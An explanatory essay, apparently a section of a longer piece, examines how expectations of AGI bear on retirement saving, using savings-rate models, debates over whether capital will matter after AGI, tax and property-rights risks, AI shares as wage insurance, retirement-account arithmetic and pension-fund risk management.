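| Chance that savings will matter | Best savings rate, no pension | Rate under the rule | Best savings rate, with pension | Rate under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50% | 50% | 40% | 40% |
| 80% | 44% | 40% | 33% | 32% |
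| 60% | 37.5% | 30% | 25% | 24% |
| 40% | 29% | 20% | 14% | 16% |
| 20% | 17% | 10% | 0% | 8% |

With a pension of that size, the rule is almost exactly right until savings become very unlikely to matter. Even without a pension, following it at 60 percent does only about as much harm as losing 1.3 percent of one's wealth. Someone who dislikes uneven consumption more strongly should cut less. With an aversion of 2, no pension and a return of zero, the best rate at 60 percent is about 44 percent of wealth.

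The percentages are shares of lifetime wealth rather than of a paycheck, so only the relative cuts apply to a real savings plan.

In the model, a 50 percent chance of extinction before retirement lowers Soares's best savings rate from 50 percent to 33 percent if he has no other retirement income. Saving nothing, as he has chosen to do, is best only if his existing savings and future pension are worth at least half of the rest of his wealth, or if extinction is much more likely than not. Soares may well meet one of these conditions, since "more than 50 percent" could mean 90 and he still has savings in his old Google account.

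In November 2026, Annapurna posted *Has anyone here stopped saving for retirement?* (2026) on LessWrong, a forum where many people expect AGI soon. When the thread was a few hours old, it had only two replies, both defending saving. One argued that someone with an 80 percent chance of dying within two years still needs a plan for the 20 percent chance of living a full life. The model supports this for someone with no other retirement income, who would still save 17 percent of their wealth.

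### When AGI is a reason to save more

The rule fails if AGI takes away people's other income but leaves their savings intact. Suppose the person in the model expects later wages and a public pension worth half of their current wealth, and would lose both in a future where capital is decisive. If AGI is impossible, the best savings rate is 25 percent.

| No AGI | Other income gone, savings keep their value | Savings don't matter | Best savings rate |
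|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 0% | 25% |
| 60% | 0% | 40% | 6% |
| 60% | 10% | 30% | 22% |
| 60% | 20% | 20% | 30% |
| 60% | 40% | 0% | 40% |

The chance of AGI is 40 percent in each of the last four rows, but the best savings rate ranges from 6 to 40 percent. The best rate rises above the starting 25 percent once the chance of losing other income reaches about 13 percent. To decide how much to save, a person therefore needs to know what AGI would do to their income as well as when it might arrive.

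These results depend heavily on the assumption that someone without savings would have nothing. If the government provided a small income worth a tenth of today's wealth, the 30 percent in the fourth row would fall to about 26 percent, and most of the reason to save more would disappear.

Maresca finds a similar reversal in the model where households race to accumulate wealth before AGI. The race makes them save about 80 percent of output at first. If wealth doesn't affect who controls AI, households instead spend more than the economy produces for the first 5 to 12 years, because they expect to be much richer later. Neither result is a realistic forecast.

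### Whether capital would matter more after AGI

Saving more makes sense only if ownership is valuable after AGI. The essay *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI* argues that it will be. Today, someone without money can get ahead by working hard or starting a company. If AI does all work better than humans, money could buy results that used to require talented people, and talent alone would earn nothing. People's influence would then depend on the wealth they already had.

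Several commenters on *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI* replied that its argument doesn't make saving worthwhile. If AGI makes goods extremely cheap, people could live comfortably on tiny savings or none. One commenter argued that living in a cheap apartment instead of a nice house to save half one's income is a large sacrifice today, while owning a whole planet later would let someone do little more than owning half of one. Another disagreed because money might buy a longer life or greater intelligence, which people would want in almost unlimited amounts.

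The essay's author later wrote that personal saving was never the main point. The larger worry was that governments and companies would have less reason to care about people whose work they no longer needed.

People also disagree about what would happen to the wealth of existing capital owners. *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, Scott Alexander's reply to the essay, describes one possibility in which everyone has equally good AI investment advisers and earns the same return, so each person's share of total wealth stays where it was when AGI arrived.

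In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel (2025) expect wealth to become more concentrated instead. Rich people save more and can buy into private companies, whose share of US corporate capital has risen from 8 percent in 2000 to 19 percent. New machines have also helped to limit inequality until now by raising wages, and full automation would end that effect. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or are in debt, and 42 percent owned no shares in 2022. The poorer half hold about half of their wealth in real estate, mostly their own homes, which would do little to give them a share of an AI boom.

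In contrast, *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024) predicts that today's owners of capital will lose ground. Europe's landed aristocrats controlled most of the capital and much of the government when the Industrial Revolution began. But most of the growth came from new kinds of capital, such as factories and railroads, and went to newcomers. After AGI, the newcomers might be AI systems that own property themselves.

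A falling share of the economy would not necessarily make savers poor. Suppose the economy doubles ten times, and whoever owns capital at the start of each doubling receives half of the new wealth, while newcomers get the other half. The original owners' share falls to about 6 percent, but they become 58 times as rich. Trammell and Patel accept that people could live far better even as they lose control of the economy, and that may be enough for a retiree. They recommend starting early and taking unusually large risks to people who care about their rank, and warn that most who do so will probably go bust.

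Alexander also objects to competing for rank. In *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership*, he suggests that people who fear ending up in a "permanent underclass" should do something generous that the future will remember. One commenter doubted his reasoning because it depends on the rich staying generous to distant strangers.

How widely people own capital may also affect how large the economy becomes. *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (Bayraktar, 2026) models households that can't insure against losing the value of their skills. In the model, automation lowers average consumption when many workers are exposed, retraining goes badly and a few people own the gains. It raises consumption when ownership is broader and productivity gains are larger. Bayraktar estimates that the US economy is close to the boundary between these cases,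 but the estimate relies on rough indicators of today's AI, which leaves most work to people.

### Whether owners would keep what they own

The case for extra saving depends on fairly secure property rights, because shares are useful only if courts enforce ownership and governments let owners keep the proceeds. In the savings model, a 20 percent chance that capital becomes decisive raised the best savings rate from 25 to 30 percent. With a one-in-three chance that owners would lose their savings in that future, the best rate falls back to 25 percent.

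Ordinary taxes would not greatly reduce the incentive to save. If savings earn 15 percent a year after AGI and the government takes 2 percent of wealth a year, savers still earn about 13 percent, far more than they earn now. Heavy redistribution, such as high taxes on AI profits with the money shared among all citizens, would reduce the incentive more, because it would shrink savings and also give everyone an income that makes savings less necessary.

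Redistribution could leave ordinary households better off even if it were very wasteful. Chen gives an example in which the economy grows tenfold but ordinary households keep only a twentieth of their former share, so their consumption falls by half. A 30 percent tax on AI owners would raise that consumption to 3.5 times its original level, even with more than a quarter of the money lost to waste. The transfer would be affordable, but legislators would still have to pass the tax.

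Trammell and Patel think redistribution should be politically easier after full automation, as long as democracy lasts, because governments would no longer need to let people keep their earnings to encourage hard work. But investors can avoid a national tax by building their next data center in a country with lower taxes. If they move only new investment, they need about a decade at a 5 percent return to have twice as much capital there as at home, and less than a year at a 100 percent return. Trammell and Patel conclude that an effective tax would require international agreement, which could be very hard to reach.

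The seizure of their property is a greater danger for savers. Workers today can strike, and governments need them to pay taxes and to be willing to serve as soldiers and police. AGI and robots could remove all these sources of influence, and a ruler with a robotic army might take small investors' property without fearing a revolt. Trammell and Patel think citizens could keep real power after their work loses its value, but only if they deliberately arrange to preserve it.

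Small shareholders could also lose out even if they keep their legal rights. Managers know far more about a company than its outside owners do, and AI managers might widen that gap. They could keep profits inside the company for decades, or pass them to partners the shareholders have never heard of.

### AI shares as insurance against lost wages

Someone who fears losing their job to AI can buy shares in AI companies, which should do well if that happens. Chen's model gives a rough idea of how much this would protect them. In its baseline example, a sudden leap in AI raises total consumption by 50 percent but lowers the typical investor's by 25 percent. AI companies' dividends become 3.2 times as large, while other companies' rise by 20 percent.

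The protection is expensive. If such a leap has a 1 percent chance each year and carries no risk of extinction, investors in the model pay 26.5 times dividends for AI shares and 13.3 times for others. A worker who wanted the rise in dividends to replace $60,000 of lost wages would need about $720,000 of AI shares, more than most workers ever save. Those shares would pay about $27,000 a year before the leap, while other shares bought with the same money would pay $54,000. The protection would therefore cost about $27,000 a year in forgone dividends for as long as AI didn't take the job.

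Even these figures may be too favorable, because much of the gain could go to private companies or customers instead of listed AI companies. AI shares can also crash in the same year that their owner loses a job, for instance in a recession.

### How common plans do with and without AGI

| Response | If AGI doesn't come | If AGI brings shared abundance | If wages vanish and capital is decisive |
|---|---|---|---|
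| Stop saving | Poverty in retirement, or much higher saving later | Almost no loss | Dependence on the government or relatives |
| Keep savings accessible | Often higher taxes or a lower return | Little difference | Money to live on while other support is uncertain |
| Hold a broad mix of shares | Ordinary market returns | Gains that matter little | Gains if listed companies keep the profits and owners keep their shares |
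| Add AI shares | A loss if buyers paid too much | Gains that matter little | Partial replacement for wages |
| Hold fewer long-term bonds | Often a lower yield | Protection if interest rates rise | Protection if rates rise, but a missed gain if safe rates fall |
| Delay irreversible choices | The cost of waiting | Little difference | More ways to respond |

If AGI causes human extinction, the only response in the table that helps is to stop saving, because the person will have spent the money before the extinction.

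People who expect AGI sometimes avoid retirement accounts because they don't want to lock money away until old age. In the United States, many of these accounts postpone income tax and charge a 10 percent penalty on most withdrawals before age 59½. Suppose a worker pays 24 percent tax on income and 15 percent on investment gains, and savings earn 7 percent a year. If the worker saves a dollar of pre-tax pay and withdraws it after ten years, a retirement account leaves $1.30 after tax and the penalty, while an ordinary account leaves $1.38. After 35 years, if the penalty no longer applies, the retirement account leaves $8.11 and the ordinary account $7.01.

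Withdrawing early leaves about 6 percent less than the ordinary account, and waiting leaves about 16 percent more. If an employer matches the contribution in full, withdrawing early leaves $2.60, nearly twice as much as the ordinary account, provided the worker has stayed long enough to keep the match.

Many households already have little accessible money. Quiroz-Gutierrez cites a Federal Reserve survey in which only 55 percent of US adults had enough emergency savings to cover three months of expenses. If AGI ended a person's job and public support took two years to arrive, three months of savings would run out long before then.

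Long-term bonds are also riskier for some people than for others. When the real interest rate rises, the price of a 30-year inflation-linked bond falls sharply, but the issuer still makes the promised payments, so a retiree who planned to live on them can still do so. The fall hurts someone who has to sell early, or who could have waited a year and bought the same income for much less.

People who stop saving can start again later, but they then have to save more each year to reach the same goal. The 30-year-old from the earlier example needs to save about $6,000 a year until 65 if savings earn 4.5 percent above inflation. Starting at 35 raises that to about $8,000 a year, and starting at 40 raises it to about $11,000. Late savers could invest at the start of an enormous boom if AGI arrives safely, which is a common defense of waiting, but only if they still had wages to invest.

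Selling a home, leaving a licensed profession or buying an annuity (a contract that exchanges savings for a fixed income for life) can be hard to undo. Delaying such a decision is most valuable when useful information will arrive soon. Several forecasters now expect superhuman AI before 2030, so the next few years should show whether they were right. Waiting has risks too, and someone who postponed having children until forecasters agreed about AGI might wait too long.

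### What pension funds and actuaries do

A pension fund that has promised its members an income for life must keep saving even though AGI might arrive. Its actuaries estimate the cost of that promise by predicting how long members will live and converting the future payments into a present value. Many funds then buy bonds that pay out when the pensions are due, so that a change in interest rates affects the value of their assets and of the promised pensions about equally.

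Suppose a fund owes $100 million in 30 years and the interest rate is 2.5 percent. The promise costs $47.7 million today. If the fund buys a 30-year zero-coupon bond for that amount, changes in interest rates don't matter. If it buys a ten-year bond instead, it is betting on interest rates:

- If the rate rises to 5 percent, the promise costs only $23.1 million and the bond is worth $37.5 million, a surplus of $14.4 million.
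- If the rate falls to 0.5 percent, the promise costs $86.1 million and the bond is worth $58.1 million, a shortfall of $28 million.

AGI could push interest rates up or down, so a fund that sold its long-term bonds because it expected explosive growth would be taking a large risk.

Funds that match their assets to their promises still need ready cash. By September 2022, many British pension funds had borrowed money to do this matching. When government bond prices fell suddenly, lenders demanded more collateral and the funds had to sell bonds quickly, which pushed prices down further until the Bank of England stepped in. Higher interest rates had made the pensions cheaper to fund, but didn't provide the cash the funds needed that week.

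In *Ghosts in the Code, Shadows in the Ice*, an essay for the Society of Actuaries Research Institute, Ali (2026) imagines retirement in 2045, with robot caregivers and insurance that machines buy for themselves. Ali expects ready cash to remain the most immediate concern and argues that actuaries should plan for extreme outcomes rather than averages. The essay is speculative and gives only Ali's views, but the tools it recommends already exist.

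The conditional tail expectation is the average cost in the worst cases. Suppose a fund considers 100 equally likely futures. Its pensions cost $100 million in 90 of them, $130 million in six and $300 million in four. The fund would need $130 million to cover 95 of the 100 futures, even if the cost in the four worst doubled. The average cost in the ten worst futures is $198 million, and the same doubling would raise it to $318 million. A fund worried about AGI learns more from this average because it reflects how bad the rare cases are.

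AGI could make retirement more expensive by lengthening lives, but higher interest rates could offset the increase. At a real interest rate of 3 percent, an income of $30,000 a year for 30 years costs about $588,000 at retirement. If AGI led to treatments that added 20 years of life, the cost would rise to about $772,000. If AGI also raised the real rate to 5 percent, the cost would be about $548,000, which is less than the original $588,000. A fund that tested longer lives and higher interest rates separately would miss how much they offset each other.

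Pension funds handle ordinary uncertainty about life spans by pooling many people, since those who die early leave money for those who live to 100. Pooling doesn't work if every member starts living 20 years longer at once. The fund would then have to raise contributions, cut pensions where the law allows, or ask an employer or government to pay.
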